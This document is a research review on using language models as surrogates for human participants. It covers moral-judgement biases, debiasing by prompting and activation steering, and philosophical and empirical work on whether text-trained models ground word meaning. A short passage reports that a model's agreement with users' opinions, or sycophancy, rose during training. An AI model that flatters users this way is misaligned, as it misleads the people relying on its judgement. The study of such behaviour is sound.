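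Cheung's team then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. These two biases therefore seem to come from turning a model into a chatbot, unlike the biases that Itzhak's team traced to pretraining. The comparison does not separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training, and it covers only one family of models.

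The size of the effect on newer models is less certain. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend will kill an injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version the friend will do so only if you ask, and in the second the friend will do so unless you object. A model that recommends doing nothing in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended doing nothing both times in 18 per cent of the dilemmas, Grok 4.3 in 12 per cent and GPT-4o in 6 per cent. Lee's team had selected dilemmas likely to provoke the bias, and had no human answers for comparison. Doing nothing also always meant answering "no", so the test cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no".

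Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the sources of yes-no bias in ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 1.35 million trials. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models looked unbiased when Huang reversed the question, but still favoured one verdict whichever label stood for it. When models answered in free text and another model classified the decision, the results correlated well with separate ratings on a graded scale (median 0.87). Researchers who want a model's moral judgement may therefore do better to change the answer format than to correct the yes-or-no answers afterwards.

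### Asking a model to reason

Lee's team also tested eight mostly older models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, with four prompts meant to reduce the bias. The table shows the average percentage of dilemmas in which the models chose inaction both times, chose action both times, or consistently preferred one outcome.

| Prompt | Inaction twice | Action twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
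| Answer directly | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| Think step by step | 14 | 14 | 72 |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21 | 11 | 68 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40 | 5 | 54 |
| Answer, imagine the reverse default, answer again | 57 | 1 | 42 |

Thinking step by step halved the rate of double inaction, but about half of that reduction was a shift to double action, which is just as inconsistent. In Gemma 3 27B, double inaction fell from 30 to 4 per cent while double action rose from 5 to 23 per cent. Arguing the opposite case, which psychologists recommend for people, made the models worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that when a model is asked to give a tentative answer first, it then justifies that answer. Stating a principle first avoided this in most models, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's double inaction from 49 to 90 per cent.

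Reasoning gives similarly mixed results in frontier models. Huang tested 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting and found that requesting reasoning changed the form of the yes-no biases without removing them. Reasoning seemed to help against anchoring in price negotiation, but not reliably against a shop's nudges.

Training on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to improve reasoning, does not necessarily help either. In Yang's study, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent during this kind of training, which was the model's last stage. This is possibly because a reward for correct answers gives a model no direct incentive to disagree with users on questions that have no correct answer.

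Knipper and colleagues report that larger models reduced bias by up to 39.5 per cent and more detailed prompts by up to 14.9 per cent. But 39.5 is also the gap in percentage points between their most and least biased models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and o4-mini, which differ in training as well as size.

### Warnings and changes inside the model

*CogBias* tested warnings, such as an instruction to think carefully and use only objective facts, on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Without a warning, the models chose the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent by chance. Warnings reduced this preference, raising scores for independence from position by 40.5 points on a 100-point scale. They also raised accuracy by 5.9 points on questions that invite social stereotypes, but lowered it by 4.4 points on judgement biases such as anchoring and sunk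 cost. A model can easily ignore an option's position once told to, but a warning about anchoring doesn't supply the right estimate.

The same researchers then changed the two open models from the inside. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. The team averaged the difference between the activations for prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it. While the model answered new questions, a program subtracted a multiple of this difference, v:

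new activations = old activations − α × v

This reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent. But subtracting the learned directions worked only 1.6 per cent better than subtracting random ones, and a direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a particular bias. Correcting judgement biases also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 tests of other abilities by 19 points, although Llama lost less than one point.

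Yang's team used a similar method to reduce sycophancy by 5 to 11 points on a 100-point scale, with little loss of coherence. They tested only 20 prompts, and only OLMo 3's reduction was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

### Better assistants and less human surrogates

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often serve them well, so developers have to choose which ones an assistant should keep, perhaps based on how well each works in practice.

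A surrogate should instead make the same errors as people, about as often. On the wheel-of-fortune test, it should have an anchoring index of 0.36, while an assistant that gives estimates should score 0. Training that moves a model from 0.36 to 0 makes it a better adviser, but a company that used the trained model to simulate shoppers would underestimate the effect of a high list price.

The two aims conflict only over errors that people and models share. People in Cheung's studies did not lean towards "no", so removing a model's bias towards "no" would serve both aims. Reducing its omission bias to the human level would also serve both, but reducing it further would help only a model used as an adviser.

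Developers could train separate models for the two jobs. Centaur is a step in this direction, since its tuning data came from people in experiments. However, its lack of a strong omission bias doesn't show that it resembles those people, because a surrogate can be less biased than the people it represents.

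## What grounding means and whether language models lack it

Centaur and most other surrogates learned about people from text. Many philosophers and linguists doubt that a system can learn what its words mean from text alone, however its developers tune it. On this view, when a simulated patient writes "it hurts", the model has only produced a phrase that tends to follow certain other phrases. These critics usually say the model lacks grounding, the connection between words and what they are about. But researchers use "grounding" for several different connections, and a system can have one without the others.

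### Four kinds of grounding

The sentence "The stove is hot" can illustrate four of these connections. Sensorimotor grounding ties words to perception and action. Most people associate "hot" with a feeling on the skin and an urge to pull the hand away. Referential grounding ties words to the things in the world they are about. "The stove" refers to an appliance in the kitchen, and the sentence is false if that appliance is cold.

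Social grounding comes from taking part in a shared practice. A cook who calls out that the stove is hot as a colleague reaches across it is giving a warning, and the colleague may complain if the stove turns out to be cold. Environmental grounding concerns how an agent's actions turn out in a simulated world. If an agent in a simulated kitchen puts a plastic bowl on the hot stove, the program can report that the bowl has melted, even if the model predicted otherwise.

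Someone born unable to feel heat or pain lacks part of the usual sensorimotor grounding of "hot", but can still talk about a particular stove and warn others about it. A heat sensor that plays the word "hot" above 60 degrees connects the word to a simple kind of perception. But it takes no part in the practice of warning, and would play the word even in an empty kitchen. When a text-only model runs an agent in the simulated kitchen, the program checks every action, but the model has no senses. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's word "stove" refers to stoves.

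The checks are also only as reliable as the simulation. Smallville's program let agents walk into an occupied one-person bathroom, so they could not learn by acting that the room was full.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that only referential grounding can settle whether a model's words have meaning apart from what readers give them. Connecting the word "dog" to a mental picture of a dog, for instance, doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs. Linking "bachelor" to "unmarried" likewise doesn't explain what makes either word about anything. Language models plainly learn such links between words, which philosophers call relational grounding, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns against ignoring the internal organisation these links produce. But a model could relate "stove" correctly to "kitchen", "gas" and "burn" without any of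 the four words referring to anything.

### The case that text is not enough

The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Words have meaning only through a link to something beyond language.
2. Text contains the forms of language but not that link.
3. Therefore, training on text alone cannot give a system the meaning of words.

Its best-known precursor is the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could correctly answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says whether he did.

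Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for which symbols to pass out in response to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. People outside send in questions in Chinese and receive answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that he would still not understand any Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules would not either, because it would have nothing more to go on than he does.

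One reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But Searle assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, no system inside him does, which supporters of the reply deny.

In 1980, Searle concluded from his Chinese room thought experiment that running the right program is not enough by itself for a machine to understand. He accepted that a machine could understand, because he counted brains as machines. His conclusion was narrower than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* suggests when it describes the thought experiment as an attempt to show that digital computers can never understand language.

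In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. An adult might just manage it by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts. A learner with no first language would find only more meaningless symbols in every entry.

Harnad's solution was to connect some basic words to the senses. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and then recognise a zebra the first time they see one. The new word is grounded through the words in its description. Harnad suggested that neural networks, the kind of program that language models are built on, could learn which visible features distinguish a horse from a donkey.

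Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the argument to language models. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a real window. A language model's training data contain many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn which intents go with which expressions.

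They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from the patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after messages about ropes and nails. A takes this as a sincere compliment. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

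Searle attributes the link between symbols and their meanings to the causal powers of the brain, Harnad to the senses, and Bender and Koller to people's purposes in communicating. A model could therefore satisfy one of these requirements and fail another.

### What the octopus can and cannot do

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They typed a version of the bear emergency into GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and it responded, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do much better. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that these models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the islanders might never notice the octopus.

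A sceptic can respond that the questions turned out not to require understanding. Bender and Koller anticipate this response for programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. They accept that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on human translations, this might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. A sceptic who says the same of every task can still conclude that models lack meaning, but can no longer predict that the lack will show in what they write.

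Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They exempt systems trained on reading comprehension questions, because those data also include information about how pieces of text relate in meaning. Instruction tuning and preference training add similar information, so the argument applies most directly to base models, and today's chatbots are not a clean counterexample to it.

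Form is also hard to separate from meaning. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever receiving a program's output, and then has to execute a program. They call this task unfair by design. But colleagues pointed out to them that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could acquire some meaning from these tests, provided that its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

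A unit test is text, so if it can supply part of the link between form and meaning, the premise that text contains only form needs qualifying. Ordinary writing has rough equivalents, such as a recipe followed by a reader's complaint that the cake burned. Whether a model can learn to use them without special help from its developers is an empirical question.

### Borrowed reference and shared practice

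Most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this example to argue that a speaker does not need direct contact with what a word refers to. People rely on a chain of teachers, books and scientists that leads back to actual uranium, and a model trained on human writing could be another link in such a chain. Even if meaning requires a connection to something beyond language, the model could then have one through the people who wrote its training data.

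One reply is that people borrow reference for only some of their words. Someone who reads about uranium already knows from experience what metal and illness are, much as Harnad's learner already knows horses and stripes. A text-only model has to borrow reference for all of its words. In a 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they still think the model's words can refer.

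The disagreement partly depends on what reference requires. If referring to a thing requires being able to pick it out, a model that has only received text cannot refer to stoves, but most people cannot refer to enriched uranium either. If it requires only the right chain of use connecting the word to the thing, experience may be unnecessary. In Harnad's middle position, a word can be grounded through a description, provided that the words in the description can eventually be traced back to words grounded through the senses.

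Bender and Koller also question whether reading alone can make anyone part of a language community. They cite experiments in which brief sessions with a live speaker taught infants from English-speaking homes to distinguish Mandarin sounds, but television and radio did not. In another study, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned an object's name from an adult attending to it with them, but not from a voice behind a screen. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it.

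These studies are good evidence that children learn language through social contact, but they cannot show that every learner must. Language models learn German grammar from text alone, so they clearly learn differently. The studies bear more directly on the social side of meaning. A child who shouts "hot!" for fun soon finds that people stop reacting. A model's training text may describe this many times, but nobody ignores the model's own false alarms while it trains on that text.

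Preference training gives models something closer to a social response, because people judge what the model has written. Users also correct models in conversation, for example by explaining which of two stoves they mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this kind of adjustment communicative grounding. It lets the user and the model use a word for the same thing, but it presupposes that the word can already refer to something.

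### Traces of the world in text

The premise that text contains only form is also weak because the world influences how people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the order of clauses often follows the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici", and that words for related things tend to occur together. They also argue that training favours models that reconstruct the situation behind a text. There are far more ways to describe a kitchen fire than there are kinds of kitchen fire, so a model needs fewer parameters to represent the fire and derive the descriptions than to memorise each description.

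The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without rules or a picture of the board. Its activations still encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. When the researchers altered the activations to flip a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which shows that the model was using this information to predict moves.

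Othello suits this kind of learning unusually well because its rules are fixed and the list of moves completely determines the position. A conversation about dinner, by contrast, leaves out most of what is in the kitchen. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect training on text prediction to produce such representations only in limited domains.

Text can also systematically misrepresent the world. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs, which are common in life but rarely described in writing, presumably because few people bother to state how many legs a dog has. A model that relied only on how often people write something could rate a three-legged dog as fairly normal. Whether models actually make such mistakes has to be measured.

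### Functions acquired in training

Carrying information about something is also different from meaning it. Smoke carries information about fire, but it is not a claim and cannot be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add a condition from philosophical theories of how brains represent things: an internal state must have the function of carrying its information, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Animals have hearts today because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When one of them responds to an edge that is not there, as in certain optical illusions, it misrepresents the scene.

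The immediate function of a language model's internal states is to predict the next token, and success at this depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference training adds functions whose success depends on the world. If raters compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, training strengthens states that help the model produce true answers, and it does so because of the information those states carry. A model that sometimes invents facts could still be grounded on this account. Its inventions would count as errors because the states behind them have the function of tracking the truth.

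The philosopher Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal part of training determined whether a model's output has meaning, when base models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since even quite simple organisms have internal states that represent things.

Cojocariu (2026) raises a more difficult objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, comparing the model with a frog. A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so the flies help determine which frogs survive. A model that writes something false, by contrast, gets a low score from a human rater. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is only derived from the rater's.

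Research on sycophancy gives this objection some support, because when raters prefer agreeable answers, training on their ratings strengthens states in the model that track what people like to hear. Training on problems with checkable answers avoids this, but it suits mathematics and code better than questions such as whether a bath is too hot for a baby.

Cojocariu argues that grounding begins with a living creature's encounters with the world. A child has usually seen and touched a cat before learning the word "cat", which then attaches to those experiences. Cojocariu also argues that no test conducted in language could distinguish this kind of grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. If that is right, a surrogate could completely lack this grounding without it ever affecting a survey answer.

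Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate a similar consequence of their theory with a thought experiment. A developer fills a new model with random numbers that happen to match the parameters of a fully trained model exactly. According to the theory, the trained model's words can refer to things but the new model's cannot, because the new model has no history of selection. However, training history can affect a simulation only through the model's parameters, so the two models would assign the same probabilities to every possible answer and imitate people equally well.

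### Images, robots and tools

Many current models train on images as well as text, and many agents use tools, so the premise that they have access only to text is out of date. How much this helps depends on which sceptical argument one accepts. Bender and Koller agree that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs or with records of whether a conversation succeeded, so their conclusion does not extend to a model trained on captioned images.

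Searle's Chinese room argument also applies to a robot with a camera. He imagined that some of the Chinese symbols entering the room came from the camera, and that some of the symbols he passed out moved the robot's arms and legs. He would know neither of these things and would still only be matching shapes, so in his view adding cameras would not produce understanding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also reject the idea that images or a body automatically solve the grounding problem, but for a different reason. CLIP, a model from 2021, learns to match photographs with captions. Connecting words to pictures gives it a limited form of sensorimotor grounding, but its training rewards only correct matching. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into a series of steps, and other software moves the robot. Nobody trained the language model on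 whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to.

Training that does depend on success is more promising. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 experiment in which an agent explored a simulated room and was told a made-up name for each object it looked at, in sentences such as "This is a dax". The program then moved the objects and rewarded the agent for carrying out instructions such as "pick up a dax". They have little doubt that the agent's words referred to things in its virtual world. In their 2026 post, they point to newer robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on language, images and records of the robot's own movements.

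Most language model agents fall between these cases. A search tool returns more text. A simulated kitchen can reject an impossible action, but unless developers train the model on the results, the correction exists only in the agent's record of the task. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the model, the surrounding program or the whole loop represents the world in such a system. If the record includes the fact that the stove is on, the agent as a whole can act on it, but the model would have no trace of it in a new session. Rejecting impossible actions could make a simulation more accurate without settling whether the model's words have meaning.

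### Prediction without understanding

Even if a model's words refer to things, the model might not understand them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges, but nobody would say a single neuron understands what an edge is. They do not claim that language models understand language or are conscious.

Whether a model is conscious is a further question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) separates the abilities that people attribute to a machine, such as planning and communicating, from experiences such as pain and pleasure. A system could have the abilities without the experiences. For example, a model simulating a patient might describe a burn accurately, and a doctor might find the description useful for teaching, even if the model feels nothing.

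Fluent writing is weak evidence on either question. Freire and colleagues discuss the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people credit a program with more understanding or empathy than its workings justify. They suggest that the effect could grow stronger as programs get better at conversation.

A simulation can be useful without understanding anything. Searle had no objection to using computers as tools for stating and testing ideas about the mind, a position he called weak AI. A researcher could fully accept his Chinese room argument and still use language models as surrogates for human participants, as Horton and colleagues do, to find ideas for real experiments.

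In everyday cases too, a person can predict something without understanding it, or the reverse. Someone with a long record of high tides at a harbour can forecast next week's tides without knowing that the moon affects them. A woman may understand why her brother left a job even though she could not have said when he would leave. GPT-4's success in predicting the results of survey experiments therefore does not show that it understood why the treatments worked.

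The octopus is a human surrogate because it stands in for B, and it does this well while the conversation stays close to earlier messages. Those messages might not contain the pattern needed to predict how B would react to something new. But a person who understands B could also guess wrongly, and a model with enough relevant text might guess correctly.

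## Evidence on grounding and its importance for simulation

If learning mostly from text leaves gaps in what models know about human life, experiments should be able to find them. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters if the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems do not measurably differ. Several teams have looked for such differences by giving models tasks that psychologists use to study how people understand words. Finding a difference would not by itself show that it makes simulations worse.

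### Listing what comes to mind

According to one group of psychological theories, people understand abstract words such as "justice" through related experiences, feelings and social situations. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested whether language models do the same by repeating two human experiments on 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

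In one experiment, 21 models each listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also sorted all the answers into four categories. For the word "sympathy", "hug" counts as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association, a category for symbolic links and other abstract words.

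The researchers calculated what share of each word's properties fell into each category. For each category, they correlated the model's shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. A model could therefore mention feelings as often as people do and still score close to zero if it mentioned them for the wrong words.

| Source of the lists | Internal states (%) | Verbal associations (%) | Correlation with people |
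|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5 | 26.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5 | 44.7 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5 | 48.1 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6 | 47.9 | 0.26 |

The correlation for people is an estimate of how closely two groups of participants would agree. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.38. Larger models did no better than small ones. Qwen3 8B scored 0.37, while Gemma 3 27B came last with 0.20, below Gemma 3 4B.

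When the researchers asked the three models in the table for 12 properties instead of four, the share of internal states stayed at about half the human figure or less. Telling the models to draw on moments when they had personally experienced the concept made all three models' answers less like people's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation fell the most, from 0.26 to 0.16.

Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself. The original participants responded to German words, while the models received English translations. Different coders also sorted the human and model answers, and may have drawn category boundaries differently. The other experiment is stronger on both points, because it used English words and the researchers could check their automatic coder against the original study's labels. The best correlation on its 235 abstract words was 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people.

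That experiment also included 119 concrete words, on which the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, although 0.53 is far below the human figure of 0.92. The models did better on words for things that people can see and touch, whereas one would expect them to do worst on these if a lack of senses were the whole problem. Perhaps people write more fully about objects than about the feelings that an abstract word brings to mind.

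The same 21 models did much better when they only had to give ratings. They rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as how strongly they related the word to emotion or taste. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average correlation with human ratings, 0.76 against an estimated human ceiling of 0.87, and larger models generally did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78 per cent of the human ceiling when rating and 32 per cent when listing.

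The models therefore have much of the relevant information, but when they write freely, they do not use it as people do. This matters for open-ended interviews with simulated people. A model might correctly rate "freedom" as an emotional word, yet play a refugee who talks about freedom mostly in terms of rights and democracy. A researcher could ask about feelings directly, but then could not find out whether the simulated refugee would have mentioned them unprompted.

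### Features inside the model

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for this information inside two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate patterns called features. To find useful features, they removed the last word from riddle-like sentences and recorded which features were active just before the model would have supplied it. One sentence, about friends who jump out of the dark on a birthday, ended in "surprise".

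For most dimensions, the best-matching feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features tracked the human ratings more closely than the model's own explicit ratings did. When the researchers held a social feature at a high value in the 4B model, the share of social properties in its lists rose by 14.7 percentage points. The same method raised the share of internal states by 9.4 points and the share of sensorimotor properties by about 5 points.

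These results suggest that the features influence what the model writes, but a feature that tracks a sense need not contain anything like a sensation. For example, one of the sensory features responded to edible foods, and a model could form such a feature just by learning from recipes and restaurant reviews which words belong with eating.

### Ratings of the senses and of movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people one sense at a time in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,400 words that large groups of people had already rated on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as pleasantness and size, were not about a particular sense or movement. Six covered senses, including awareness of the inside of the body, and five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or feet.

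The researchers gave the models almost the same instructions as people. At first, the models replied that they had no body and could not experience the words, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience". The new wording tests knowledge about people in general.

They then compared how well a model agreed with individual people and how well people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

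| Model | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movement than about other features, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Walking is a plausible example of the first explanation, because people write about where they walked much more often than about which muscles they used.

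The finding on the senses no longer holds for ratings. In the experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, the average correlation across five sensory dimensions was 0.85 for GPT-5.4, 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correlations for movement were still low, at 0.43, 0.39 and 0.12 respectively. However, only one of the 14 dimensions measured movement, and the small Gemma 3 12B had the highest correlation on it, 0.69. The larger models may have interpreted that question differently from people.

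### What training on images changed

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the newer models had improved most on dimensions closely related to vision. How closely a dimension related to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. The improvement extended to touch, which makes sense because an object's appearance often suggests how it feels.

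But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the images may not have caused the gains. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Chlapanis and colleagues compared Qwen3 at two sizes with versions that accept images. The versions with images did slightly worse at listing properties and clearly worse at rating words. The paired models may also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison cannot show that images do harm, but adding images does not guarantee more human-like concepts.

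Text can supply some of the missing information if it contains the right examples. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. They compared how near or far apart the model and people placed the words. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model received no new sensory input.

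Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English score, to 0.58. The Dutch data covered only the senses, yet the model's ratings of movement improved as well. But a model trained on the ratings in the form of a question-answering task hardly improved at giving ratings. Wu and colleagues conclude that the form of the training task matters as well as the human judgements in it. Training a simulated patient to rate words for pain therefore might not help it describe pain convincingly.

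### Colour knowledge without sight

People blind from birth offer a natural test of how much language can teach about a sense. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born with little or no sight understood colour words in much the same way as sighted people. A person can learn from conversation that orange lies between red and yellow, or that people associate red with danger, without having seen these colours.

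*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) cites research in which language models reproduced people's associations between colours and adjectives from language alone. This may be enough for many simulations. For example, a model simulating a sighted shopper must reproduce how shoppers react to a red label, but it need not have seen one to do so.

The evidence from blindness does not extend easily to a system with no senses. A blind person who hears that red is a warm colour may never have seen red but has felt warmth, and can use touch, sound and emotion to interpret what other people say. So the studies show that language can make up for much of one missing sense in a person who has the others. Blind people also learn from far less language than a language model does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read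 GPT-3's training text.

Some knowledge of colour may also be hard to put into words. A sighted decorator can see that two white paints do not match, even if nothing written on the tins indicates it. A simulated customer would need an image or a measurement to notice the mismatch.

### What a simulated person lacks

A surrogate has to get more than words right. *Simulating Subjects* (Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) lists six characteristics of current models that are likely to make simulated people less realistic, including disembodiment, atemporality, bias and uniformity. Kozlowski and Evans also contributed to the position paper by Anthis and colleagues, which calls the main obstacles to simulation tractable, so they do not see the lack of a body as a reason to abandon the method.

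Wang, Tang and He (2025), in *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek*, add that training data contain little about people's inner states, life histories and incentives. For example, someone who was once betrayed by a friend may be slow to trust a new colleague and may never write down why. People can also hide their motives or be unaware of them. These arguments are reasonable, but the paper does not measure how much any of these gaps changes a simulation. Each gap should affect some behaviour that researchers could test.

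Hunger is one of the easier cases to test. Researchers could ask people before and after lunch to choose between a small snack now and a larger one later. They could offer agents the same choice, with a sentence in the prompt about when the agent last ate. If that sentence changed the agents' choices as much as lunch changed people's, the agents' lack of a stomach would not matter for simulating this choice. But the agents might overreact to the sentence, as Park's simulated participants did to experimental treatments.

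Training on text is least likely to help a model reproduce effects that people do not notice. A person who does not realise that hunger has made them impatient will blame the slow queue, and a model that learns from their account will attribute the impatience to the queue too. Comparing the agents with people's actual choices would reveal this error, but comparing them with what people say about hunger might not.

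Fatigue should make people more careless near the end of a long survey. When a program asks a simulated respondent every question in a new session, later questions are no more tiring than earlier ones. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), some scholars count the lack of fatigue in simulated respondents as an advantage because it allows longer questionnaires. This helps a researcher who wants considered opinions, but it is a serious fault if the researcher is using the simulation to find out whether a questionnaire is too long.

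Real losses should make people more cautious, so one might expect models, which have nothing to lose, to be less averse to losses than people. Wang and colleagues' review, *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, reports this result for mostly older models. But the size of human loss aversion is uncertain. Yechiam and Tarabeih used two abstracts that reported very different human averages, and GPT-4o's own loss aversion was close to the lower one.

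The review also reports that models valued future rewards less than people did. A lack of bodily needs does not explain this, because a program that never gets hungry or old has no obvious reason to be impatient. Many human participants also only imagine the money they might win or lose, so they have nothing at stake either. A better test would measure how much people's choices change when the money is real, and then check whether telling agents that the money is real produces the same change.

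A continuous past should affect habits and trust. A program can give an agent a life story as text, as Park's team did with its interviews. But a person who has bought the same coffee for ten years may reach for it without thinking, while an agent has to retrieve and act on a sentence about coffee. The review cites research in which models failed to form realistic habits. Researchers could follow real shoppers for several months, give agents the same purchase records, and compare how quickly each group switches when the price rises.

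Lasting relationships should make people treat friends differently from strangers, even when a friend has just behaved badly. An agent's 20-year friendship may be only one line in its prompt. The review cites a test in which GPT-4's score for human-likeness fell from 51 per cent after three turns of conversation to 13 per cent after 20, but this is weak evidence about friendship, which lasts far longer. Researchers could have pairs of friends and pairs of strangers play repeated rounds of the trust game, then check whether agents with matching histories forgive a low repayment as often as the people do.

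### Other explanations for the same failures

If agents failed all these tests, the lack of a body could be the cause, but so could assistant training, because a company may prefer a chatbot that defines justice clearly to one that responds with anger about an unfair trial. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore compared two base models with their post-trained versions on the listing task.

The base version of Gemma 3 4B scored 0.41 and the post-trained version 0.37. For Qwen3 8B, the scores were 0.45 and 0.36. Both base models mentioned internal states more often, in 23 to 24 per cent of their answers compared with 17 to 18 per cent after post-training. Post-training may account for part of the gap between models and people, but the base models were still much closer to the other models than to people. Base models need several examples to follow the task, and those examples can influence which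 properties they list.

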